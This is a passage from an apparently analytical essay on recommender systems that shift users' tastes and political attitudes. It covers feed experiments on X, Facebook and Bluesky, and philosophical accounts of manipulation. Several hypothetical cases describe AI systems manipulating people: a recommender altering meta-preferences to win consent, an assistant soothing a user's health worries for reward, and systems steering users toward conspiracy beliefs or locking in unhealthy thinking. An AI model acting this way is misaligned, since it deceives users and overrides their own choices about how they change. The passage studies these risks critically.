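That requires a better measure of liking than the learned model, which estimates preferences only from what people choose. The platform would need to ask users regularly how much they enjoyed comparable films. It would also need data from people whose tastes had moved in the desired direction, because without it the forecasts would be guesses. Ashton and Franklin also suggest that the recommender show users the preferences it has inferred, so they can check them. Someone who had watched several 1970s musicals could then say whether they liked such films or the viewing was an anomaly.

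Users may also want limits on how the recommender reaches the target. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose capping how far and how fast a system may move someone from a baseline, and requiring that the person approve of the course of events at the end. The baseline can be something other than no intervention, and for education they suggest a human tutor. They admit that no intervention is a poor baseline when a person's existing path is harmful, as in addiction.

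Their formula would not suit lasting change, however, because it limits the total distance from the baseline, summed over every step. A user who reached 0.6 while the baseline stayed at 0.3 would add another 0.3 to that total at each step, just by continuing to like documentaries. Their other limit, which they describe as a limit on speed, caps the distance at any one time. If it were 0.1, the user could never get past 0.4. For user-directed change, it would make more sense to limit how much the user's taste can move from one step to the next.

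Finally, the recommender must not gain by changing the target. If it persuaded the user to be content with a liking of 0.1, the penalty at that level would vanish and it would score 10, more than any other option in the example. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge this weakness in their own proposal, since a system that respects meta-preferences could still try to alter them. One defence would be to score the recommender against the user's original stated target, and to let the user revise it only in a settings page that the recommender does not control. Someone would still have to decide whether the earlier or the later wish should count when a user changes their mind.

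### Evidence from real users

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week Netflix experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. In each group, Netflix replaced some of its usual recommendations with titles from one category, such as television series, to check a model of how recommendations affect what people watch. A platform could check forecasts of preference shifts in a similar way, though this experiment concerned the effect of exposure on viewing rather than on preferences.

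*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning changed watch time by less than 1% in YouTube's live tests, which covered individual components rather than a complete new recommender. Such small effects give no sign that the system greatly increased watch time by changing users' tastes, though tests of watch time could easily miss a slow change. The bedtime experiment adds little evidence on this question, because Luo and colleagues favour an explanation that involves no change in users' tastes.

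A platform could test the penalty directly by randomly assigning consenting users to a recommender with or without it. Before assigning them, it would record the model's predictions of how far each group's tastes would shift, then later compare these with changes in how users rated the same few films. A third group could use a recommender that worked toward a target each user had chosen, to test whether the learned model can help people change their preferences as well as limit shifts caused by the recommender.

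## Feeds that changed political attitudes without users asking

Field experiments show that a feed can change people's political views, though usually not by much. On X, people who switched from a chronological feed to the platform's algorithm held more conservative views seven weeks later than people who had not switched. Other researchers have re-ranked feeds to make Democrats and Republicans less hostile to each other, with small effects. The participants had not asked for these changes, so the experiments do not test user-directed change, but they give a rough idea of how much a feed can change people's views, which the simulations had to assume.

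### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a "For you" feed, which its algorithm selected and ordered, and a chronological "Following" feed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. A total of 4,965 people completed the final survey, and about 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed most or all of the time.

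This amounted to two experiments. About 1,200 participants had been using the chronological feed, and roughly half of them switched to the algorithmic one. The other 3,800 or so had been using the algorithmic feed, and about half of them switched to the chronological one. The table shows the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people typically differ from one another.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
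|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All attitudes to policies and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome except the one in the last row, while switching it off had no significant effect on any of them. A shift of 0.12 would move a person from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. 25% of those who switched to the algorithm considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

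Gauthier and colleagues collected the first 100 posts from each feed for several hundred participants. Conservative posts were only slightly more common in the algorithmic feed (17%) than in the chronological one (15%). The feeds differed more in who wrote the posts. News organisations wrote 27% of posts in the chronological feed but 11% in the algorithmic one, while political activists wrote 22% in the chronological feed and 27% in the algorithmic one. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change in attitudes, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

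### Whether the change would last

The algorithm also affected whom people followed. Among participants who started on the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. The increase was especially clear for follows of conservative activists. As a result, if the users who switched had gone back to the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who never left it.

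Gauthier and colleagues think switching the algorithm off made no difference because long-time users had already followed the accounts it introduced them to, and they kept following them. The Facebook news experiment found similar inertia.

But nobody in the X experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again, and the final survey took place while people were still on their assigned feeds. The evidence for persistence comes from comparing people who had chosen the chronological feed with people who were on the default algorithmic feed. The researchers adjusted for differences in age, education and other recorded characteristics, but acknowledge that people who choose their own feed might also react differently to a new one.

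Even if the change lasted, it could be because people kept seeing conservative posts rather than because their views had settled. To find out which, researchers could return people to the chronological feed, restore the original list of followed accounts for a random half, and survey everyone a few months later. If only the people who kept their new follows still held the changed views, the feed would be sustaining the change. The same distinction matters for user-directed change.

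### Why earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found nothing

During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta moved people from algorithmic to chronological feeds in an experiment that included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* that the people who were moved spent much less time on the platforms and saw noticeably different content, but their political attitudes did not change significantly over three months.

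Switching the algorithm off had no effect in either the Meta experiment or the X experiment. The Meta experiment had no group that switched the algorithm on, so it could not have detected the effect that Gauthier and colleagues found. The comparison was also awkward because Meta made temporary emergency changes to its ordinary Facebook feed after the election to make untrustworthy news less visible.

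A second Meta experiment left the algorithm on but showed people less from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced such content from about 54% to 36% of what people saw and found no measurable effect on eight political attitudes. With 23,377 participants, they could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. The overall effect on X was roughly that size, so a slightly smaller effect on Facebook could have gone undetected.

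Facebook users also saw less political content. It made up about 7% of what the median user saw there, whereas about half the posts in the X experiment were political. Another Meta experiment, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, cut content from untrustworthy sources by about 70% without changing attitudes, but the average user had seen little of that content before the cut.

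### Re-ranking feeds to reduce hostility

Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation, dislike of the other party combined with loyalty to one's own. Researchers usually measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a party's supporters from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Feeds designed to change these ratings have moved them a little.

In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues re-ranked the X feeds of American users (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025 under a different title). A browser extension sent each post to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four of these features counted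 as hostile. After three days of normal use, the extension for a week moved hostile posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's feeds. Each treatment had its own control group, and 1,256 people finished the study.

People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. In both cases, the true effect could be close to zero or above 4 degrees. Re-ranking also changed how angry and sad people felt while scrolling, but these effects did not show up in the final survey, the day after the experiment ended. The treatments had no significant effect on likes, reposts or time on X.

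*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether similar methods work on several platforms, in a larger and longer trial. Jonathan Stray, who led it, had also helped plan the Facebook experiment that has no published results. The 9,386 participants were randomly assigned to their ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives. A browser extension applied the alternative rankings to Facebook, X and Reddit on desktop computers for up to six months around the 2024 election.

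Two of the five alternatives ranked posts and comments higher if they showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of those two also ranked insults and outrage lower. A third replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans. A fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected supporters of both parties to find valuable. The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum.

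On average, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100, because they felt warmer toward the other party and cooler toward their own. The two rankings with the largest reductions, 0.042 and 0.044, were the one that also ranked outrage lower and the one that added news.

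This evidence is weaker than the size of the trial suggests. The researchers registered ten main outcomes in advance, and with that many, one could easily reach statistical significance by chance. All five rankings had effects in the same direction, but they shared a control group, so the five results are not independent. The similar result from Piccardi and colleagues makes chance a less likely explanation.

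The new feeds reduced hostility but had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other party or support for political violence. Daily time on the platforms changed little, falling by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit and rising by 0.32 minutes on X. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (0.038 standard deviations), mainly because of the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that these rankings may have removed posts people valued.

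### An experiment on Bluesky that changed perceptions more than opinions

The study in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, Doyle and colleagues, 2026) used Bluesky, which lets outsiders build their own feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 Americans used either a chronological feed, a feed ranked for engagement or one designed to reduce the influence of extreme users. After the election, people on the engagement feed saw 57% more political posts than those on the chronological one, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026).

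The engagement feed also made people think their own side disliked the other party more. It did not measurably change how extreme their own opinions were on abortion, immigration, gun control and three other issues. The differences between feeds were generally within 1 point on a 100-point scale.

This does not necessarily conflict with the X experiment, because Brady and colleagues measured how extreme people's opinions were, not whether they had moved left or right. If everyone had moved slightly to the right, many Republicans would have become more extreme and many Democrats less so, and average extremity might not have changed. Bluesky's users also lean left, so its engagement feed would probably not have promoted the same posts as X's.

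After the election, participants said they enjoyed Bluesky more with the feed that limited extreme users than with the engagement feed, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). Enjoyment is closer than an opinion on gun control to what the person with the comedy clips cares about. But the feed may have shown participants better posts without changing the kind of posts they enjoy.

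### Who chose the direction

The table sets out who or what decided which way each feed would push, and when the researchers checked the result.

| Experiment | What set the direction | Change in attitudes | When researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | X's own ranking system | 0.12 standard deviations toward conservative positions | After about seven weeks, still on the assigned feed |
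| Piccardi and colleagues, X | Researchers | 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party, or 2.5 colder | The day after the experiment |
| Stray and colleagues, three platforms | Researchers, partly through a competition with expert judges | 0.027 standard deviations less polarised | While the new rankings were in use |
| Brady and colleagues, Bluesky | Researchers, who built one feed to resemble commercial ones | No detectable change in how extreme opinions were | Weekly, while the feeds were in use |

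X's system mostly ranked posts by predicted engagement, and posts in its algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. Ranking by engagement could by itself produce a conservative tilt if conservative activists are good at attracting reactions. Gauthier and colleagues also cite research showing that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. Still, they say the effects depend on the platform owner's preferences, and an experiment from outside the company cannot show whether anyone intended the tilt.

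Engagement does not show that users wanted these posts. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter users preferred political tweets from the chronological feed to the ones the algorithm chose. In the X experiment, the people whose views moved had all been using the chronological feed, which they had to choose actively. That choice suggests, if anything, that they did not want the algorithm.

The researchers who tried to reduce hostility had a more defensible aim. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that designing algorithms to shift attitudes raises serious ethical and political questions, and they say they want to make political conflict more constructive, not to remove it. Many users would probably welcome that. But someone who believes the other party threatens democracy might regard feeling warmer toward it as a mistake, and few people would ask to feel cooler toward their own side.

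Under the measure of benefit from the first section, it matters who chooses the change, because the same change can help one person and set back another. Suppose two people would rate the other party at 30 degrees with their ordinary feeds and at 32 with a re-ranked one. The first wants to feel less hostile and sets a target of 50. The re-ranked feed leaves them 18 degrees short instead of 20, a benefit of 2. The second thinks 20 is the right rating, so the same feed leaves them 12 degrees away instead of 10, a benefit of −2. If an experiment reports only the average change in warmth, both people count as successes.

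### Whether taking part amounts to endorsement

The participants, most of whom were paid, agreed to a research procedure, such as using a particular feed or installing an extension. To endorse a preference shift beforehand, they would have had to know roughly what the shift was likely to be and approve of it. In the X experiment, even the researchers did not know which way people's views would move.

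Researchers who wanted to shift attitudes in a particular direction had good reason to say little about it, because participants who know a study's aim may give the answers they think the researchers want. Piccardi and colleagues told people only the essentials about the purpose of their study. Afterwards, 74% said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they can hardly have endorsed the change. Others guessed at changes the researchers had not made.

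The people who saw more hostile posts had consented in the same way as everyone else. They became colder toward the other party, but it would be strange to say they had endorsed that change.

Endorsement after the fact is easier to study. Participants in the Bluesky experiment were promised full details of their feed at the end and an option to keep using it. Keeping the feed after learning how it works would be some evidence that they approved of it, but not necessarily of any change in their attitudes. Researchers could also tell participants the average shift and ask whether they would be glad to have changed in that way. They could not tell any one person how much they had changed, because a 2-degree difference is too small to separate from ordinary variation in that person's answers. Even if participants approved, the influence could still have been manipulative, since people may approve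 of a change only because it has altered their standards.

A better design would ask everyone at the start how warm they would like to feel toward the other party. Researchers could then see whether re-ranking brought people closer to the level of warmth they said they wanted. The question would add a minute to the survey, and it would not reveal who was getting which feed because the control group would answer it too.

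### How far attitudes can stand in for preferences

Some of the outcomes in these experiments are close to preferences. Ranking inflation above health care is a preference about what a government should do, and a feeling thermometer rating of Republicans measures how much a person likes them. Other outcomes are mostly beliefs. Whether the investigations into Trump were contrary to the rule of law is partly a factual and legal question, so someone could change their answer after reading new claims without changing what they want.

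Tastes probably change differently from political attitudes. A post can give a reader a reason to support a policy, but no argument will make the person with the clips enjoy a dull documentary. They have to watch documentaries and find that they enjoy them more. Political attitudes may therefore change faster than tastes when a feed brings new information. But they may also be harder to change, because many people's politics are tied to their identity, family and friends.

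The new follows on X come closest to showing what people liked, but following is a behaviour, and it could reflect preference discovery as well as preference change. A conservative who had never come across a particular activist could like that activist's posts at once, without any change in preferences. Attitudes changed mainly among Republicans and independents, which is consistent with discovery, but also with people accepting messages close to their existing views and ignoring the rest.

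### How large a shift a feed might cause

The effects in these experiments are small compared with the change people want when they ask for a new taste. Suppose a user's liking for documentaries is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the user wants it to be 0.6, and the standard deviation across users is 0.25. That is a change of 1.6 standard deviations, about 13 times the overall shift in attitudes on X.

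A user-directed feed might do better than these experiments suggest. It could raise the share of documentaries from 10% to 50%, whereas conservative posts on X rose by only two or three in every hundred, and its user would be trying to change. The extension in Stray and colleagues' trial could not alter what people saw on their phones, where most social media use takes place, so a platform that changed the feed everywhere might get larger effects. An average shift of 0.12 could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that most people stayed where they were and a few moved a long way.

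Big changes in exposure can still produce small changes in attitude. The downranking on X removed about 91% of the hostile posts people would have seen, and their ratings of the other party rose by 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale. More time did not obviously increase the effect. By the final survey, participants in the three-platform trial had spent about three to four months with their new feeds, yet the change was about as large as Piccardi and colleagues found after a week. The trials used different rankings, so this comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that small shifts keep adding up. That would fit the version of the worked example in which a pull back toward the starting point stops taste from moving further.

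Detecting small effects also requires large experiments. A simple comparison of two equal groups needs about 1,100 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.12 standard deviations at the usual significance level. Measuring everyone beforehand would reduce that number, but it would still be far above the 21 people in the experiment on gradual routes into a music genre.

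## How change that users endorse differs from manipulation

Two hypothetical users, Ruth and Omar, subscribe to the same music service. Ruth tells the service she wants to learn to enjoy classical music and accepts its offer of a three-month plan. Omar asks for nothing, but classical recordings cost the service less per hour than pop, so it gradually adds more of them to his playlists. After three months, both have gone from 0.2 to 0.6 on a scale of how much they like classical music, and both say they are glad. The service has helped Ruth make a change she wanted, but it has probably manipulated Omar.

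A user who was manipulated and a user who chose to change can end up with the same tastes and approve of them equally, so the difference must lie in how their tastes changed. The obvious safeguard is to ask users beforehand whether they want the change, though the service can influence their answer. Approval given afterwards is weaker evidence that they wanted it, because the change itself may have produced the approval.

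### Asking before recommending

Ashton and Franklin propose a recommender that would learn a user's meta-preferences, such as Ruth's wish to enjoy classical music, and the user's preferences about how their tastes change. Before showing a recommendation, the system would predict its effect on the user's preferences and ask whether the user was comfortable with that effect. If the user said no, the system would presumably recommend something else.

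They compare this to film ratings, which warn viewers about a film's content before they watch it. But they point out that a rating does not tell viewers how the film will affect them. A request for consent would have to tell users how the recommender will affect them, which is much harder to predict. Even in a simple simulation, the learned model in the earlier section on penalising preference shifts underestimated how much harm a recommender would do.

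Asking about every item would also be impractical, because one song barely changes anyone's taste and a heavy user may see hundreds of items a day. Asking about a whole course of recommendations would make more sense. The service could tell Ruth that a third of her songs would be classical for three months, that it would start with pieces close to the film scores she already likes, and that some people on the plan never come to enjoy the music. She could then accept, shorten or refuse the plan.

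Ashton and Franklin acknowledge a weak point, which is that a system might change people's meta-preferences first. Suppose the service asks Omar whether he would like to get into classical music, and he says no. For the next month it shows him videos about great composers and playlists with titles like "Music for Brilliant Minds". Then it asks again, and he says yes. It has not played him any classical music without permission, and his answer is sincere. The recommender could learn this sequence by trial and error, without anyone at the company planning it, if it earns a reward whenever a user accepts and also controls what users see before the question.

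The service could also ask for consent to show the videos, since they too are likely to change a preference. But it could then influence how Omar feels about having his wishes changed, and the same problem would recur at each higher level. Ashton and Franklin allow for any number of levels, so a practical rule has to stop at one of them. One option is to keep the timing and wording of the consent request out of the recommender's control, and to make a refusal binding for a year. Ashton and Franklin leave open how easily a system could change meta-preferences. These are relatively stable, which should help, but a music service could influence them over many years.

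### Wanting to want, and knowing why

Consent matters here partly because people can endorse some of their desires and reject others. Harry Frankfurt's best-known example is an addict who wants a drug but also wants not to want it. Frankfurt calls this person a "passive bystander to the forces that move him", a phrase that Brown quotes. On this view, people who act on desires they endorse are acting on their own will. Ruth's new taste is her own in this sense, and she wanted it before she developed it.

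But Omar now likes classical music and is glad that he does, so his desires also agree with each other. Brown calls this agreement volitional alignment. If it were all that mattered, Omar would have no complaint, but Brown argues that living authentically also takes self-understanding, which includes knowing what one wants and which desires one really endorses.

Brown illustrates the risk with Farah, an invented character who grew up in a conservative Muslim family and now considers herself a progressive Muslim. Her social media feed keeps showing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and she limits contact with her relatives to overcome this side of herself. But she may be seeing the posts only because she lives in a part of London with many Muslim residents.

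Omar could make a similar mistake. He might notice all the string quartets and conclude that the service had detected a refined taste in his listening history, when it actually recommended them because of their cost. His approval would then rest partly on a false belief about himself. If he learned the truth, he might withdraw his approval, or he might not care, just as few people mind having found a favourite restaurant through an advertisement.

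Still, a recommendation is not suspect just because nobody asked for it. Brown worries that people whose feeds showed only what they requested would miss discoveries such as the journalist Ellie House's realisation that she was bisexual. Brown suggests that a recommender could tell users which groups they behave like and ask whether they want to see more of what those groups like. The service would have done little wrong if it had played Omar some Schubert because it predicted he would enjoy it, and had told him so.

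### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

On the account in *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), the service manipulated Omar because it hid its influence. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's judgement and coercion removes the acceptable alternatives, but in both cases the person knows what is happening and makes the decision. Manipulation interferes with the decision without the person's awareness, usually by exploiting a weakness.

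Susser and colleagues give the example of someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. If friends parade martinis in front of this person, they are not manipulating anyone, because the person can see what they are doing and take it into account. Suppose other friends, knowing that the person worries about gaining weight, secretly agree to share articles about the calories in alcohol, and the person decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation, even though the person agrees that not drinking is the better choice. By the same reasoning, the service would be manipulating Ruth if it secretly gave her worse pop songs to make the classical music sound better, even though she chose the target.

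The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that it is hard to say what an influence must reveal to avoid being hidden. Does a government that puts graphic health warnings on cigarettes have to explain the psychology that makes them work? Susser and colleagues think not, because people can guess roughly why the warnings are there. But the influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to require the warnings so that smokers would drink instead. Omar's case is similar. A playlist labelled "made for you" leads people to assume that the service chose the songs because they would like them.

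Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, deny that manipulation has to be hidden. For them, it is enough to undermine someone's ability to choose in ways that serve their goals, for example by exploiting a passing whim or a mental shortcut. Many such weaknesses have just as much effect when people know about them. Ashton and Franklin agree. (Brown lists Benn and Lazar among those who define manipulation as hidden influence, but they explicitly reject that view.)

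Susser and colleagues argue that a supposed case of open manipulation is coercion if the person cannot resist, and that a person who can resist but doesn't has simply acted for bad reasons. This argument works better for a martini than for a playlist, because Omar could skip any particular sonata, but three months of small exposures might change his taste without ever giving him a clear decision to make.

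Suppose the service told Omar, "We're playing you more classical music because it costs us less." Susser and colleagues would probably no longer call this manipulation. Benn and Lazar still might if, for example, the service played the cheap recordings late at night, when it knew he was too tired to change the playlist. They also object to concealing a fact that would have made the influence less effective if the person had known it. This suggests checking whether Omar would have gone along with the change if he had known the reason for it.

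Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Manipulation*, takes seriously the worry that explanations of an algorithm can be manipulative. A label such as "chosen to broaden your horizons" could be partly true and still present a cost-saving choice as a favour to the user.

Susser and colleagues add that the influence counts as manipulation only if someone intends to hide it. This condition is hard to apply to recommenders, because an engineer may only have told the system to reduce costs. Klenk has elsewhere defined manipulation as careless influence. On a definition like that, the service could manipulate Omar by influencing him without regard for whether the change was good for him, even if nobody meant to hide anything.

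Whichever definition is right, Omar has not suffered much. Benn and Lazar think manipulation is worse the more effective it is and the further the result falls short of what the person would otherwise have chosen, and Omar ended up with music he enjoys. The service did not gain much from him either. If classical music costs it 2 cents less per hour, and its share of his 40 hours a month rises from 10% to 50%, the service saves 32 cents a month. Across 10 million subscribers, that is $3.2 million a month. Benn and Lazar are more concerned about effects on this scale, and about the power such effects give companies over whole populations, than about the effect on any one user.

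### The earlier self and the later self

Ruth approved of the change beforehand, and Omar only afterwards. Carroll and colleagues explain in their 2024 paper why an AI system that aims for either kind of approval can go wrong. In one example, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant was trained to maximize her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries brings more reward than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up truly satisfied, although her earlier self might have been horrified.

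In another example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, while doing nothing lets him return to his usual self. Bob rates being shown the theories at −100 the first time and at +100 once he believes them. If the system scores each step by Bob's view at that moment, showing him the theories for three steps gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the scoring favors converting him. If it scores every step by his final view, one step is enough to favor conversion, because the converted Bob approves of having been converted.

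Scoring everything by Bob's initial view prevents this if he starts as a sceptic. But if he starts as a believer, the system will keep him one, and if he loses his belief, it will steer him back to it. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They describe a similar risk for Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns his preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thinking, and then encourages those patterns.

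Approval given beforehand can therefore go out of date. Suppose Ruth asked at 19 to learn to like only difficult modern music, because her friends looked down on melodic music, and she now thinks that wish was snobbish. A recommender that kept working toward it would be following her instructions but ignoring what she has learned since.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule under which a system may influence someone only if every version of that person would rate the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing. In Bob's case, the rule permits only doing nothing. It might also forbid Ruth's plan, because one possible later Ruth is bored by classical music and resents the hours she spent on it.

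It is impossible to tell from the scores alone which self is right. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same scores can also describe influence that seems good. If the conspiracy theories were piano lessons that a child hated at first and later loved, many parents would approve. They also acknowledge that their model cannot directly represent a preference about changing one's own preferences, which is the kind Ruth has.

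A reasonable compromise is to give the earlier and later Ruth different powers. The earlier Ruth decides whether the plan starts and what it aims for, and the later Ruth can stop it at any time. If she wants to extend the plan or aim higher, the service should pause it and then ask her again, because three months of steering may have affected what she wants.

Alice is a harder case because she asked the assistant not to listen to her later. A one-day delay, like the one the Phone Dashboard app used for changes to time limits, would let her cancel the rule, but not in the middle of a craving. But the delay would do little good if the assistant had already spent months soothing her worries.

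### A limit on the size and speed of influence

Kanwal and Tran also rely partly on later approval, which the converted Bob might well give. But they combine it with bounded influence, their cap on how far and how fast a system may move someone from a baseline.

Let *p*(t) be the person's expected preferences at time t with the recommender, and *q*(t) their expected preferences under the baseline. In slightly simplified notation, the influence at time t is the distance between the two:

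Δ(t) = distance between *p*(t) and *q*(t)

The recommender must then satisfy two conditions:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t

B limits the total influence over the whole period, and δ limits how much the system may add at any one time. Kanwal and Tran do not specify a value for either.

Suppose Ruth and Omar both rise from 0.2 to 0.6 in eight weekly steps of 0.05, and would have stayed at 0.2 with their ordinary playlists. The influence is 0.05 in the first week, 0.10 in the second and 0.40 in the eighth, for a total of 1.8 over the eight weeks. The total then keeps growing for as long as they like classical music. The formula gives the same result for Ruth and Omar.

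Both problems shrink if Ruth's baseline is a human tutor, the alternative that Kanwal and Tran suggest for education. Suppose a good teacher would have brought Ruth to 0.6 in ten weeks, at 0.04 a week. The recommender is then 0.01 ahead of the teacher after one week and 0.08 ahead after eight, and the teacher catches up by week ten. The weekly gaps add up to 0.40, and the total stops growing. Omar never asked for a teacher, so his baseline remains his ordinary playlist and his total keeps rising. The limit can distinguish Ruth from Omar, but only after someone has chosen a baseline for each of them, and that choice depends on who asked for the change.

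The formula can also miss influence because it compares expected preferences, which are averages over possible outcomes. For example, a feed might be equally likely to raise someone's liking from 0.5 to 0.8 or lower it to 0.2. The average is still 0.5, so if the person would otherwise have stayed at 0.5, the formula shows no influence. Calculating the distance for each possible outcome before averaging would fix this.

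Even a corrected limit restricts only how much a system changes people. It would be a useful backstop, because a service that had misread Ruth's wish, or talked her into it, could do only limited damage before someone noticed. But it would also allow small changes that nobody wanted.

### Five tests applied to the two listeners

The arguments so far suggest five questions to ask about any change in a user's taste. The table applies them to Ruth and Omar.

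| Question | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the target? | Ruth | The service |
| Did the user accept the means? | Yes, if the service kept to the plan | No, because nobody asked |
| Can the user see and reverse the change? | She knows about the plan and can stop it | He can hear more classical music but doesn't know why |
| Does approval survive a break from the system? | Unknown | Unknown |
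| Would the service have pursued the change if it had not paid? | Depends on how the service earns money from the plan | No |

Who chose the target is probably the most informative question, but it does not settle whether a change is manipulation. A friend who plays someone jazz every weekend has also chosen the target, and few people would call that manipulation. Omar's case is objectionable because the service both chose his target and hid its reason. Even Ruth's choice of target would not excuse methods she had not accepted, such as the deliberately bad pop songs.

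The service can tell users what it is doing and why, but it cannot promise to reverse a change in taste. If Ruth regrets the plan, she can stop the recommendations and go back to her old playlists, but she may still like string quartets. In the simulations, whether taste returned to its starting point depended on one of the researcher's assumptions. A service should therefore tell users that they can easily stop a plan, without claiming that they can easily undo its effects.

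One could test whether approval survives a break by giving both listeners a month without steered playlists, telling them exactly what the service had done, and then asking whether they were glad about it. This would catch someone like Bob, who goes back to his usual self once the system stops, but would probably miss Alice if the assistant has permanently changed how she feels about her health. The question should also be separate from whether the listeners still like the music. Ruth's enjoyment might fade during the month even if she is still glad she tried the music, and Omar might still love Brahms but be angry about how he came to love it.

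Payment alone doesn't show manipulation, since most piano teachers would not teach for free and nobody accuses them of it. A more useful question is what would happen if a different change paid better. If pop became cheaper for the service than classical music, the service would start steering Omar back toward pop, while Ruth's plan would continue if the service kept its word. A company could test this by hiding costs from the recommender for a random group of users. If those users heard much less classical music than everyone else, cost was driving the recommendations.

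Suppose Omar took a month's break, learned the real reason and was still glad. His approval would count for much more than it did at the start, because it would no longer depend on ignorance or constant exposure. The service would still have acted wrongly, because it did not know how he would feel and had not tried to find out.

### Wishes that come from other people or from the question

The discussion so far takes Ruth's request at face value, but she may have asked for classical music because it carries prestige and she feels left out when her colleagues talk about concerts. Brown describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and regrets it. If a recommender had asked her at 20 what she wished she enjoyed, she might have said contract law. Kanwal and Tran also cite feminist and critical race scholars who argue that inequality shapes what people prefer in areas such as work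 and care, so the preferences they state may not be freely chosen.

A common response is to look for the preferences people would have with full information, enough time to think and no pressure. But nobody can observe these preferences, and Franklin and colleagues argue that choosing the conditions already depends on people's meta-preferences, such as how much they trust calm reflection.

A wish can also come from other people and still be a good one. Brown argues that people come to know themselves partly through the advice of friends and family. If the service ignored Ruth's request because social pressure had shaped it, she would keep her taste in pop, which also came from friends, the charts and earlier recommendations. The service could ask whether she would still want to like classical music if nobody found out what she listened to. That would help to identify people who only want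 to impress others, but someone with a good reason, such as wanting to share their partner's favourite music, could also say no.

A related objection is that asking people what they want can create the preference they report. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people form many preferences on the spot, so their answers can depend on whether they have to choose, rate or price the options. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no strong preference beforehand. Someone with no view about classical music might therefore say yes to "Would you like to learn to enjoy classical music?" and then start to want it because they said yes.

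In one version of Brown's example, the lawyer becomes frustrated only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer. Thinking about the question leads her to want to be a painter. The question helped create that wish, but it seems to have done her good. The colleague did not mention painting and had nothing to gain from any particular answer. By contrast, a music service that offers a "Discover Classical" button has chosen in advance which taste to encourage, and the service may also save money when people press the button.

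The service could instead ask an open question, such as "Is there anything you wish you enjoyed more?" It could also compare the answers to different wordings. If 30% of users accepted classical music when the service suggested it but only 2% brought it up themselves, the suggestion would account for most of the demand. Asking again a few weeks later would filter out passing impulses, though not long-standing pressure like the lawyer's. No wording is completely neutral, so it matters whether the company asking profits from a particular answer.

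### What the EU AI Act prohibits

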